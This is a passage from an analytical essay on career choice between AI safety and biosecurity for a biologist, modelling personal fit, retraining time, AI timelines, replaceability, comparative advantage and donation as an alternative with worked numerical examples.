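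Experienced managers often fail at an early stage because they know too little about AI safety. 80,000 Hours explains that a senior manager may have to decide which partners to work with, or how to write a budget when AI could change greatly within a few years. One expert said they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate whose strategic judgement could stand in for that of the organisation's leaders. Narrower jobs, such as setting up HR or IT systems, usually require less knowledge of AI safety.

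Policy organisations lack people who have worked in government. MATS Research heard that many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that people learn much of this only on the job. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders in the field, suggests that one to three years of general policy experience is enough to start having an impact. It also lists Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI among the people employers struggle to find. A biologist who has advised a health ministry could be a strong candidate, but some government posts require a particular citizenship or security clearance. Zurek found very little recent public evidence about what policy organisations need, so estimates of fit are less certain for policy work than for research.

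Information security is in demand at AI companies, partly because a thief who copied a powerful model could use it without safeguards. Karnofsky thought that one more good person might be as valuable there as in alignment, and that the path was easier because newcomers can learn from the large security industry outside AI. But most biologists have no head start in security. Zurek adds that AI models are becoming so capable at hacking that future demand for human specialists is hard to predict.

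Communication is a realistic option mainly in non-governmental organisations, since outreach is not among the skills that AI companies or public institutions most often request. A biologist who can explain technical risks to a general audience might do well in such a job, but there are few. Zurek's data include 253 outreach vacancies, or about 84 a year.

A biologist's existing knowledge is most obviously useful in work where AI and biology meet, such as testing whether an AI model gives dangerous help to someone trying to make a pathogen. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* mentions new fellowships in this area. Such a job could count as either AI safety or biosecurity, so the biologist should estimate how much that particular job would reduce risk from both sources rather than rely on the average value of a year in either field. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example from outside existential-risk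 work. Clíodhna, who worked in health policy, moved to the intersection of AI and health after learning about alignment.

Many biologists could therefore find an AI safety role that suits them better than machine learning, but the longtermists' conclusion requires more than a wide choice of roles, because an organisation that rejects hundreds of applicants for one post does not have a good job for each of them. Biosecurity also has a wide choice of roles, including ones for founders, former officials and supply-chain experts that do not require them to have studied biology. A good project manager may suit both fields equally well, in which case F is near 1 and Cotra's advice that generalists should consider biosecurity depends on G.

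80,000 Hours often steers biologists towards pandemic work, but it also warns against choosing a less pressing problem just because it is easier to enter. If the top problem might offer ten times the impact, it recommends spending some time testing your fit for it. Both pieces of advice can be right if biologists are usually much better at pandemic work than at AI safety, and if AI safety offers well under ten times the impact for someone equally suited to both. 80,000 Hours publishes no data on how much better biologists do in pandemic work, so a biologist still has to estimate this for themselves.

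### Aptitudes and mediocre fit

Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit. He thinks it is better to stay out of AI-related work, if necessary, while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He also recommends keeping enough savings and flexibility to change jobs later, which most people find hard once they are established in a career.

This advice fits a view of careers that starts from aptitudes instead of causes. An aptitude is a broad kind of skill that a person can build in many organisations, such as running teams, advancing in government, doing independent research or explaining ideas to a particular audience. On this view, differences in success between people with the same aptitude probably matter more than differences in value between aptitudes. A person can look for the usual signs of progress, such as promotions or colleagues who would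 gladly recommend them, before any AI safety employer offers them a job.

The aptitudes view supports choosing work a person is good at, but it gives less support to staying in a particular cause. A biologist whose greatest strength is running teams can use it at an AI safety organisation, and their F may be close to 1, whereas much of a biologist's skill at growing dangerous viruses safely will be useless there. Biologists can therefore improve their estimate of f_A more by asking which aptitude explains their past success than by asking whether they are "a biologist".

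### Kaufman's move from software to biosecurity

Jeff Kaufman moved in the opposite direction, from software into biosecurity, after fourteen years as a programmer working mostly on advertising and web performance. In the video interview *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), he recalls considering work on pandemics in 2017 but concluding, after talking to people, that a software engineer couldn't do much. In 2022 someone from 80,000 Hours told him that the field had changed and now had projects for people with his background.

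Kaufman joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect pandemics that spread before anyone shows symptoms. It collects wastewater and nasal swabs, sequences the genetic material in them and searches the results for signs of an engineered or fast-growing pathogen. Sequencing produces very large amounts of data, and he had spent much of his career making programs handle such data efficiently.

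In *My mid-career transition into biosecurity* (2023), written after just over a year, Kaufman lists the skills that carried over, including programming, data analysis, technical writing, experimental design, and managing projects and people, though he wished he had known more data analysis. The list omits his detailed knowledge of web advertising and internet privacy law, and he had to learn about diseases and genetic sequencing. He also gave up seniority. At Google he had led a team of six and his calendar was nearly full of meetings. In his new job he mostly wrote code and analysed data himself. By 2026 he was Director of Detection at SecureBio, which runs the project.

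Kaufman's fit for biosecurity rose between 2017 and 2022, even though his profession stayed the same, because the field had developed work that needed his skills. Someone who ruled out AI safety five years ago may likewise have a different f_A today. But his account describes one successful move, and software engineers who tried biosecurity and left are less likely to be the subject of a video. He warned that his list of useful skills would depend heavily on the person and the situation. A biologist moving into AI safety may be able to use fewer of their existing skills, since far more fields need programmers than need people who can culture a virus.

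### What retraining costs

The rule F > G compares one year of work with another, so it leaves out the time a person spends becoming useful in a new field. Suppose that T useful years of work remain and that retraining takes s of them. If the biologist achieves nothing during retraining and then works at their full long-run fit, f_A falls to

f_A × (T − s) / T.

Losing one year out of four leaves 75% of the value, and losing one year out of two leaves 50%. The table gives the share that remains in other cases.

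| Useful years left (T) | One month of retraining | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Retraining lowers f_A, the denominator of the fit ratio F, so the break-even gap rises from F to F × T / (T − s), where T is the number of years left and s is the number spent retraining. A biologist with an F of 1.5 and four years left, one of them spent retraining, should move only if the gap G is above 2.

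How long retraining takes depends mainly on how much of the old job carries over. *Survey results* reports that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, may need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to qualify for jobs outside technical research. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional experience takes years or even decades to acquire. Retraining could therefore take a month or two for a laboratory manager who moves into operations. Someone who has to learn machine learning from scratch and then build a research record might need three years.

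Looking for a job also takes time, and employers may underestimate how much. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes six months of intense effort by a freelancer who treated their paid work as a side project, followed all the guidance they could find and still only hoped to get paid work in the field soon. Learning about AI safety may have taken a few weeks, and the rest went on proving their knowledge to employers. People who can keep working in their old field while they apply lose less, because only the working time they give up should count as a loss.

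The attempt may also fail. Suppose four useful years remain and a biologist spends six months trying to move, then returns to their old job if nobody hires them. If success were certain, G would have to exceed 1.14 × F to justify the attempt. With an even chance of success, it would have to exceed 1.29 × F, and with a one in ten chance, 2.4 × F. The threshold rises fairly slowly because the biologist loses only six months if the attempt fails. It would rise much faster if they could not get the old job back, as may happen to someone who gives up a permanent university post.

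### How many useful years remain

Forecasts of AI progress now imply very different values of T. The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when AI companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If human work on AI safety stopped being useful in mid 2028, T would be about a year and a half, and a biologist who needed a year to retrain would keep only a third of the value.

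Others expect the automation of AI research to take longer. AI systems are improving very fast at software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, argues that not much of today's AI research is of this kind. It gives a 19% chance by the end of 2027, and 30% by the end of 2028, that an AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Its median date is early 2031, which would make T about four. In surveys between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers gave an even chance that AI would surpass people in most jobs by around 2060, when most people working today would already have retired. But the last of these surveys is four years old, and AI has advanced much faster than that date would suggest.

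These dates only approximate when useful human work will end. A company may keep its researchers for years after AI could replace them, and governments may require people to approve important decisions. T also depends on the job. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed expect judgement, relationships and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable, and technical execution less valuable. A junior programmer might have two useful years left when a research manager has five. T could also be shorter than the forecasts imply if companies and governments make the decisive choices before AI can do all the research.

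For someone close to break-even, the choice of forecast can determine whether they should switch fields. Suppose a biologist has an F of 1.5, needs a year to retrain and uses a G of 1.8, the figure based on staff numbers and Cotra's midpoint risks. With ten years left, the break-even gap is 1.67, which is below G, so they should move to AI safety, but with four years left it rises to 2 and they should stay in pandemic defence.

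This comparison holds G constant, but people who expect powerful AI soon often also expect AI to account for more of the danger. If a shorter T goes with a G of 2.5 instead of 1.8, the biologist should move even with only four years left. Changing T without reconsidering G can therefore make a short forecast look like a stronger argument for staying than it is.

Nobody knows T, but the biologist can estimate the share of useful years left after retraining by dividing the expected useful years with retraining by the expected useful years without it. If T is equally likely to be two or ten years, and retraining takes one, the biologist expects five useful years if they retrain and six if they stay, so the share is 83%. Averaging the table's percentages for the two cases, 50% and 90%, gives 70%, which is too low because the ten-year case contains more years of work and should count for more.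 If a year of AI safety work is worth much more when powerful AI is close, the two-year case should get extra weight.

Karnofsky's advice to wait for a great fit also becomes harder to justify as T shrinks. If a person could double their fit by spending two years building skills, this would raise their total contribution by 60% with ten years left, but leave it unchanged with four. With three years left, they would do better to take the mediocre job, provided it does no harm.

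A short T reduces the value of slow projects in the other cause too. A new vaccine platform or an international treaty on laboratory safety may take years to protect anyone. If the biologist's project in pandemic defence produces nothing for its first d years, f_B also shrinks, and the break-even gap becomes

F × (T − d) / (T − s).

With an F of 1.5, four years left and a year of retraining, a one-year delay in the pandemic project lowers the break-even gap from 2 back to 1.5. A two-year delay lowers it to 1, so the biologist should move if G is 1.8.

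The formula undervalues projects whose benefits outlast T. A stockpile of respirators will still protect people after AI systems have taken over pandemic research, and it may be most valuable if those systems make it easier to create new pathogens. For such a project, the biologist should ask whether it will be ready before the danger arrives. A stockpile that takes three years to build could protect many people if the danger arrives in four years, but none if it arrives in two.

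## Allowing for who else would do the job

The rule F > G assumes that whoever joins a field adds a year of work to it. That assumption fails when the biologist wins a post that a runner-up would have filled almost as well. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the job about as well if the biologist did not take it. Once it is included, the good the biologist does by taking a job is

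(own output − next candidate's output) + the good the next candidate does instead.

If the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, there is no next candidate, and the biologist's contribution is their whole output.

Suppose, with invented figures, that G is 1.8 and the biologist has a fit of 1.5 in AI safety and 2 in pandemic defence. Under the basic rule, AI safety is the better choice, because 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7, which exceeds 2. But now suppose the AI safety employer has a runner-up with a fit of 1.4, while nobody else would take the pandemic job. If the runner-up would otherwise do work of no comparable value, the biologist adds only 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 by choosing AI safety, compared with 2 in pandemic defence. If the runner-up instead finds other AI safety work that nobody else would have done, and is just as good at it, that adds 1.4 × 1.8 = 2.52 and brings the biologist's contribution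 back to 2.7. AI safety is the better choice only if the runner-up has at least a 72% chance of finding such work.

The runner-up may also take a job from a third person, who takes one from a fourth. If the last person in this chain leaves the field, the field has no more workers than before, and the biologist has only slightly improved the match between people and jobs. If the chain ends in a job that would have stayed unfilled, the field has one more worker, and the biologist has added close to a full year of typical work. The biologist's contribution therefore depends heavily on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs.

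Some people ignore who else would do the job and estimate one person's impact by dividing everything a field achieves by the number of people in it. This estimate can be far too low. If a project needs three specialists, losing any one of them loses everything the project would have achieved. The estimate can also be far too high, because when 30 equally good people apply for one post, the one who gets it adds nothing to what that post produces.

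### How good the next candidate is

AI safety seems to have both strong competition for jobs and a shortage of people to fill them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified. Yet posts stay open for months, and some of the professionals had met employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

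The number of applications is weak evidence of how good the runner-up is. Recruiters described applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, and one organisation found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* (2025), a job advert from an AI policy research institute, mentions the puzzle of finding the best 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, but these figures are an illustration and don't come from a real hiring round.

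Slow hiring makes a successful candidate less replaceable, even when the person eventually hired instead would be just as good. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If someone accepts a three-year job and saves the employer another eight-month search, 22% of their output in that job is work nobody else would have done.

The data on fellowships are better than the data on jobs. MATS (2026) analysed its selection for the summer 2026 fellowship, which drew about 2,200 applicants. It made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. MATS says that in earlier cohorts, information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, though the figure for one of the three cohorts was 34%. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how their mentors rated them.

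A quarter of the variation corresponds to a validity of 0.5. Suppose that the highest scorers got offers, the next highest went on the waiting list, and output varies as much as physicists' citations. Averaging the earlier formula for expected fit over each group then gives about 2.2 times the average for all applicants for people with offers, and 1.7 times for people on the waiting list. The average fellow who takes a place from someone on the list therefore adds only about 22% of their own output, plus whatever the other person does instead. The difference could be larger, because MATS had ratings only for people it admitted, and the application scores may predict more across the whole pool.

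Some senior posts in biosecurity may have only one suitable candidate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that people he tries to recruit often ask who would take the job if they declined. He answered, "Often there's no replacement", because he knows of only one person who could do the job. He counted about three full-time people on a project to supply protective masks, which needed a permanent chief executive. Nobody was working full-time on how to distribute glycol, a vapour that disinfects air, or on how people could improvise air filters in an emergency. He was recruiting for these jobs, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage, and others may have taken some of them since. But a project's lack of staff is strong evidence that a capable person who starts it displaces nobody.

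Beginners in biosecurity face more competition. *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the Johns Hopkins centre chose 25 fellows from more than 270 applicants, or about 9%. The programme is part-time and most of its fellows already have jobs, so the figure shows demand for training and contacts rather than for jobs. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated?*, an engineering student reports seeing at least 300 applicants for every vacancy on LinkedIn and guesses that 50 or more are qualified. This is weak evidence, because a student reading adverts cannot know how many applicants are qualified.

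The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity vacancies in 2025, and about half were open to people with under five years' experience. Only 32 were labelled solely as entry-level, and employers may have filled the junior posts with more experienced people. According to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, the availability of mentors is the biggest constraint on research programmes, so a beginner who gets a mentor usually takes a place that another beginner would have had.

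Replaceability thus seems to depend more on the kind of job than on the cause. A biologist with fifteen years' experience may be choosing between a senior biosecurity post with no obvious second candidate and a junior AI safety post with many. Allowing for replaceability then makes the case for biosecurity much stronger than the fit ratio alone would suggest. This added advantage disappears if the biologist could manage AI safety researchers instead, since research managers are also hard to find.

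Founders are a special case because they create jobs. Suppose someone starts an organisation and hires four people of average fit who would otherwise have left the field. The founder's contribution includes the output of all four, minus what the organisation's funders would have achieved with the money elsewhere. When many qualified applicants cannot find a job in the field, starting such an organisation does much more than taking an existing job.

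### Carlie and Dave

So far the runner-up's plans have been assumed to be fixed. When two people can adjust to each other, the best choice for one depends on what the other will do, and that choice can be a job they are worse at. Benjamin Todd gave a simple example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018). Carlie and Dave can each work in research or in outreach, and the figures show how much good each would do in each job.

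| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is room for both of them in either job, both should choose outreach, for a total of 11. Outreach is each person's single-player advantage, meaning the job in which they would do the most good if nobody else adjusted to their choice.

Now suppose each job has only one useful place, so a second person adds nothing. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap jobs, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than he is at research. Moving him from outreach to research lowers his output by 3 units, while the same move lowers hers by 5. In Todd's terms, research is Dave's comparative advantage, but it is also the job he fits less well, because he is half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive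 as her in outreach.

Economists usually compare ratios rather than differences, and here the ratios give the opposite answer. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4, so by the textbook definition Dave has the comparative advantage in *outreach*. The right comparison depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If their values add and each job has one place, differences are the right comparison, and Dave should do research. If the values multiply, so that each kind of work is useless without the other, Dave in outreach and Carlie in research produce 4 × 2 = 8, while the other arrangement produces 7 × 1 = 7. Todd recommends research for Dave here too, but only because his appendix gives Dave's outreach as 3 instead of 4.

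For AI safety and biosecurity, adding the benefits is the better approximation, because a small reduction in pandemic risk is worth nearly the same whether or not someone else has slightly reduced the risk from AI.

### When comparative advantage matters

Todd gives three conditions under which a person's comparative advantage is likely to differ from their single-player advantage. The first is that returns diminish or that roles complement each other. The example has diminishing returns, since a second worker adds nothing. Roles are complementary when each makes the other more valuable, as running an event and marketing it do.

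Direct work and earning to give are complementary, because employees need salaries and donors need something to fund. In another of Todd's examples, a community contains 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units in direct work or donates $4, while a Dave produces 1 unit or donates $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the remaining 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn to give, even though each can donate less than a Carlie could.

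People must also respond to what others will do. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should take the research job, where she produces 2. This requires people to know which roles need filling, agree roughly on what is valuable, and care enough to change their plans. In a market, people can learn much of this from wages. Charitable salaries do not reliably rise with the good a job does, so people have to learn it in other ways.

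The third condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the work requires. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations, but 70% of people are better suited to research, some of them should move to operations. Such cases are more common when there is a mismatch, but they can occur without one. For example, if each job has one place, two people who both have Carlie's abilities would still do best to take different jobs.

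Greg Lewis, whose estimate of pandemic spending appeared earlier, qualified as a doctor before looking for a way to do more good. Few researchers in the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to help others, had medical training or contacts in public health. This helped persuade him that his comparative advantage was in research on biological risk.

Todd adds that in a large population, returns fall very little from one worker to the next, so comparative advantage may matter mainly in small groups. AI safety has more than a thousand people, so one extra researcher hardly changes the value of the next. But even a large field can have only one opening for a particular director role, and the second-best candidate for it adds nothing unless they find another job.

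The idea is easiest to apply when two people know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a man named Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or to earn money and donate to it. They compared themselves and concluded that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the better earner. Todd took the job, though without Matt he might have done more good by earning.

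### Two people and two causes

The same reasoning changes the break-even gap between AI safety and biosecurity. These fits are invented:

| | Fit in AI safety | Fit in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Let a year of typical work be worth 1 in biosecurity and G in AI safety. If both fields have unlimited places, person 1 produces 1.2G in AI safety and 3 in biosecurity. They should choose AI safety when

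1.2G > 3, or G > 2.5.

This is the basic rule, with F equal to 3 / 1.2. Person 2 does not affect it, because each person can take any job without keeping the other out.

Next, suppose there is one place in each field and both people are willing to take either. With person 1 in biosecurity and person 2 in AI safety, the total is 3 + 1.1G. If they change places, it is 1.2G + 1. Person 1 should work in AI safety only when

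1.2G + 1 > 3 + 1.1G,

which simplifies to 0.1G > 2, or G > 20. The break-even gap is eight times as large as before because AI safety gains only 0.1 from having person 1 instead of person 2, while biosecurity loses 2.

Finally, suppose person 2 would leave both fields if person 1 took the AI safety post. The biosecurity post then stays empty, so person 1's move produces 1.2G in total, compared with 3 + 1.1G if they stay. Moving is better when

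1.2G > 3 + 1.1G, or G > 30.

The large numbers come from dividing by a small difference between the two people in AI safety. The next table changes only person 1's fit for AI safety.

| Person 1's fit in AI safety | Unlimited places | One place each, person 2 moves | One place each, person 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

If person 1's fit in AI safety were 1.1 or lower, no cause gap could justify the move, because person 2 would do the AI safety job at least as well. Forecasts of fit can't reliably distinguish 1.1 from 1.2, so in practice nobody could know whether the break-even gap for such a pair was 20, 200 or infinite, only that the move would add little to AI safety and take much away from biosecurity. At the G of 1.8 estimated from staff numbers, the person in the bottom row should choose AI safety if places are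 unlimited, but biosecurity if each field has only one place.

Real fields lie between one place and unlimited places. Let q be the chance that person 2, having lost the first AI safety post, finds another that would have stayed empty, and suppose they leave the field otherwise. Person 1's move then adds 1.2G in AI safety, costs an expected (1 − q) × 1.1G of person 2's work there and gives up 3 in biosecurity. The break-even gap is

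3 / (0.1 + 1.1q).

It is 30 when q is 0 and 2.5 when q is 1, as before, but it falls quickly in between, to 14 when q is 0.1 and 4.6 when q is 0.5. Rapid growth in AI safety funding should raise q for people who can work without supervision. But q may stay low for a beginner who needs a mentor, however much money the field has.

Person 1 may be replaceable in biosecurity as well. If a third person with a fit of 2.5 were waiting for that job and would otherwise leave the field, biosecurity would lose only 0.5 when person 1 left. If person 2 leaves when displaced, the break-even gap would then fall from 30 to 5. A specialist's calculation therefore has to include who would take over their present job, as well as whether AI safety needs them.

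### Working on each other's preferred cause

These calculations all assume that the two people agree on G. Denise Melchin has proposed a way for people to cooperate when they don't. She argues that members of the effective altruism community should be willing to work on causes they don't put first, or even find compelling, if their comparative advantage lies there. In her example, Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI matters far more but trained in economics and used to campaign for farm animals. Each could find acceptable work on her favourite cause, but both causes would probably do better if the two women swapped.

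Melchin applied the argument to biosecurity too. When she wrote, the community was short of people working on biological risk, so she thought someone with suitable skills might go into it even if they considered AI safety more important.

An invented case shows both the gain and the difficulty. Ada thinks a year of typical work in AI safety is worth three times as much as a year in biosecurity, and Luis thinks the opposite. Ada's fit is 1 in AI safety and 2 in biosecurity, and Luis's is the reverse. The last two columns multiply output in each person's preferred cause by three.

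| What they do | AI safety output | Biosecurity output | Value to Ada | Value to Luis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works on their own preferred cause | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| They swap | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Only Ada switches | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Only Luis switches | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Swapping doubles the output of both causes, so both people prefer it to working separately, however strongly they disagree about G. But each would do even better, by their own values, if only the other switched. If Luis stays in biosecurity, Ada gets 4 by staying in AI safety and 3 by switching. If Luis switches, she gets 9 by staying and 8 by switching. Staying is better for her either way, and the same is true for Luis, so without some agreement neither switches. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Melchin suspected that the community was stuck in this kind of situation, where nobody takes up a less favoured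 cause because nobody expects others to.

An agreement needs trust because a career lasts for decades and no contract can hold someone to a cause. Luis might work in AI safety for two years and then return to biosecurity, after Ada has given up her place. Each person also needs to know what the other would have done without the agreement. If Luis was going to take the AI safety job anyway because he was good at it, Ada's switch lowers the result from 9 to 8 by her values and gains her nothing.

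Melchin considered direct swaps impractical in most cases and suggested two alternatives. People could change the social norm by giving credit to those who work outside their own favourite cause, and those who already do this could say so publicly. Or a donor could compensate for a switch by giving money to the cause the person leaves. A donation is easier to check than a promise about someone's career, but it helps only if the cause can use the money to replace the person's work.

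One objection is that people will not work hard on a cause they think is second-best. Melchin replied that many members of the community have changed causes at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible. She was not very motivated to work on animal suffering but thought watching videos from factory farms would change that. Motivation may still affect hiring. AI safety employers told BlueDot they wanted people who "care deeply about AI risk", and someone who takes the job as one side of an exchange may struggle to convince them that they do.

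Skills and values also tend to go together, as Melchin acknowledged. People who think AI is the greatest danger are more likely to have studied machine learning, which makes pairs like Ada and Luis less common. A comparative advantage can also disappear when new people arrive. Suppose someone who would be an excellent researcher goes into operations because the community is short of operations staff. Two years later, several experienced managers join, and this person is now needed in research but has lost two years of research practice. Some people therefore suggested comparing oneself with the whole world instead of the present community, since that is where later recruits will come from.

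A person needs a trade only if their cause gap is larger than their fit ratio. Ada's fit ratio is 2, so if she thought AI safety was worth only 1.5 times as much as biosecurity, she would go into biosecurity without asking Luis for anything. So for anyone who thinks the gap between AI safety and biosecurity is moderate, cooperation matters less between those two fields than between AI safety and animal welfare. Disagreements between the two fields are also easier to bridge, because people in both want to prevent catastrophes and value some of what the other field achieves.

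### Why the idea can mislead

Ben West, who recruited for the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, he describes people who are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and conclude that they should stay in that job and leave work at his organisation to others. Their mistake is to consider only who can supply a skill and ignore the need for it. A fairly ordinary graphic designer in an important organisation may do more good than the world's best expert on one company's database.

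A commenter illustrated the point by adapting an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook. Suppose the basketball player LeBron James could mow a lawn faster than anyone else in the world but was only average by celebrity standards at performing in television commercials. He should still make the commercial, because two hours of filming earns $30,000 and his neighbour can mow the lawn. Similarly, a virologist may be the world's leading expert on a method that no longer matters much for pandemic defence, and do little good by continuing to use it.

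West accepts that comparative advantage is the right idea when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, but he considers that situation rare. Potential applicants usually don't know who else has applied, so he advises them to apply and let the employer decide. He has no objection to a candidate who says they would be happy to lose to someone better.

He mainly criticizes a misunderstanding, and he bases his criticism on conversations with candidates rather than on a count of good and bad decisions. It is still a strong argument against turning down an AI safety job because of imagined competitors. But an employer can resolve only part of the uncertainty. The manager of an AI safety team can see that the biologist is slightly better than the runner-up, but may not know that the biologist would be far better than anyone else in a vacant biosecurity post.

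80,000 Hours recommends asking the employer directly. A candidate can ask how much they and the next-best candidate would each contribute, and what the other candidates would do if turned down. To get a number, they can ask how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of hiring them. Suppose an AI safety organisation says $300,000 for the biologist and $280,000 for the runner-up, while a biosecurity organisation says $250,000 for the biologist and $100,000 for its runner-up. Hiring the biologist instead of the runner-up is then worth $20,000 to the AI safety organisation and $150,000 to the biosecurity organisation. If a dollar does equal good at both, biosecurity is far ahead on this first estimate, even though the AI safety organisation values the biologist more. A dollar would have to do more than 7.5 times as much good in AI safety to reverse the result. The candidate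 should then adjust for what each runner-up would do otherwise, since less is lost by displacing someone who has an excellent alternative.

An employer who wants to hire the candidate has a reason to exaggerate, and few employers will discuss other applicants in detail. But even a vague answer, such as "we have three people we would be happy with", is more useful than a guess based on the candidate's friends. 80,000 Hours warns that people compare themselves with those they know, who often share their strengths. A programmer with many brilliant programmer friends may wrongly conclude that biosecurity has plenty of programmers.

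Because other people's options are hard to gauge, 80,000 Hours advises starting from single-player advantage and changing the ranking only on good evidence about comparative advantage. The biologist would therefore estimate F and G first, then change the ranking if, for example, a biosecurity employer had searched for a year without finding anyone.

### A portfolio of causes

A community can ask how its members should be spread across causes, rather than what each person should do. An 80,000 Hours article suggests that perhaps 50% of the people the organisation reaches should work on the top issues, 30% on secondary ones and 20% on 30 or more others that look promising. The article cites no survey of AI researchers later than 2022, and AI safety has grown a lot since then.

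Diminishing returns are one reason to spread people across issues, since each issue offers a few especially good opportunities a year and someone has to be working on it to take them. Working on an issue also shows how promising it is, which can correct a mistaken ranking. Having experts in many areas lets the community change direction quickly if priorities shift. Those experts also meet people who may later want to help with other problems.

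These reasons support some spread, but they don't lead to the exact figures of 50, 30 and 20, and 80,000 Hours shows no calculation for them. The figures also don't settle the choice between AI safety and biosecurity, because both can count as top issues.

If returns are logarithmic, as assumed earlier, an extra worker adds as much in AI safety as in biosecurity when the number of workers in each field is proportional to its risk multiplied by its tractability. If the two fields are equally tractable, Cotra's midpoint risk estimates imply that 93% of their combined workforce should be in AI safety, and Toby Ord's estimates imply 75%. The present share is about 87%, so the next person equally suited to both fields should go into AI safety if Cotra's estimates are right, and into biosecurity if Ord's are.

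The split does not settle who should fill which post. If the number of posts in each field is fixed and everyone gets one, the total is highest when the biosecurity posts go to the people with the highest values of

f_B − G × f_A.

The difference is what a person would achieve in biosecurity minus what they would achieve in AI safety. When G is 5, it is 3 − 6 = −3 for person 1 in the example above and 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 for person 2. Both numbers are negative, so each would do more good in AI safety if there were room for both. With one post in each field, person 1 should take the biosecurity post, because the loss from moving them out of AI safety is 3, compared with 4.5 for person 2.

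## How large the gap must be before fit stops deciding

Under the rule F > G, a biologist whom no AI safety employer would hire should stay in pandemic defence however large the gap is, because their f_A is close to zero and their fit ratio is therefore enormous. But the rule leaves out the option of taking any paid job and donating to AI safety. Dickens (2020) used this option in *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness, Then Personal Fit In Career Choice* to argue that fit hardly matters if one cause is astronomically better than the rest.

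Dickens was responding to the claim, sometimes made by longtermists, that some causes matter 10^30 or 10^40 times more than others. Suppose a person's special skills let them do as much good in cause B as donating $100 million a year to it. They could instead take a minimum-wage job and donate $100 a year to cause A, which would do more good than their career in B if a dollar does more than a million times as much good in A as in B. In that case, even a top moral philosopher with poor earning prospects should give up philosophy for any job that lets them donate a little to A.

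Dickens expected most people to find a reasonable job in the better cause, so he thought few would have to rely on such small donations. He also doubted that causes differ by a factor anywhere near a million, and concluded that people should still take fit into account.

### The donation ceiling

The same reasoning sets a limit at much smaller gaps. Let W be the yearly donation to cause B that would do as much good as a person's direct work there, and let D be what they could donate to AI safety each year from another job. If a dollar does G times as much good in AI safety as in B, donating is better when

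D × G > W, or G > W / D.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the person's work is worth $1 million a year to cause B and they could donate $20,000 a year. The ceiling is then 50. If G is above 50, they should donate, however badly they would do in an AI safety job. If G is below 50, they should work in B as long as G is also less than F. In Dickens's example the ceiling is a million because the donation is so small.

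People who work in B can also donate part of their salary to AI safety. If this person could give $5,000 while working in B, the other job adds only $15,000 in donations, and the ceiling rises to 67.

G in this formula compares dollars, so it can differ from a gap that compares years of work. When a field has money but lacks people, an extra dollar achieves less than you would expect from the number of workers. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Benjamin Todd, gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter.

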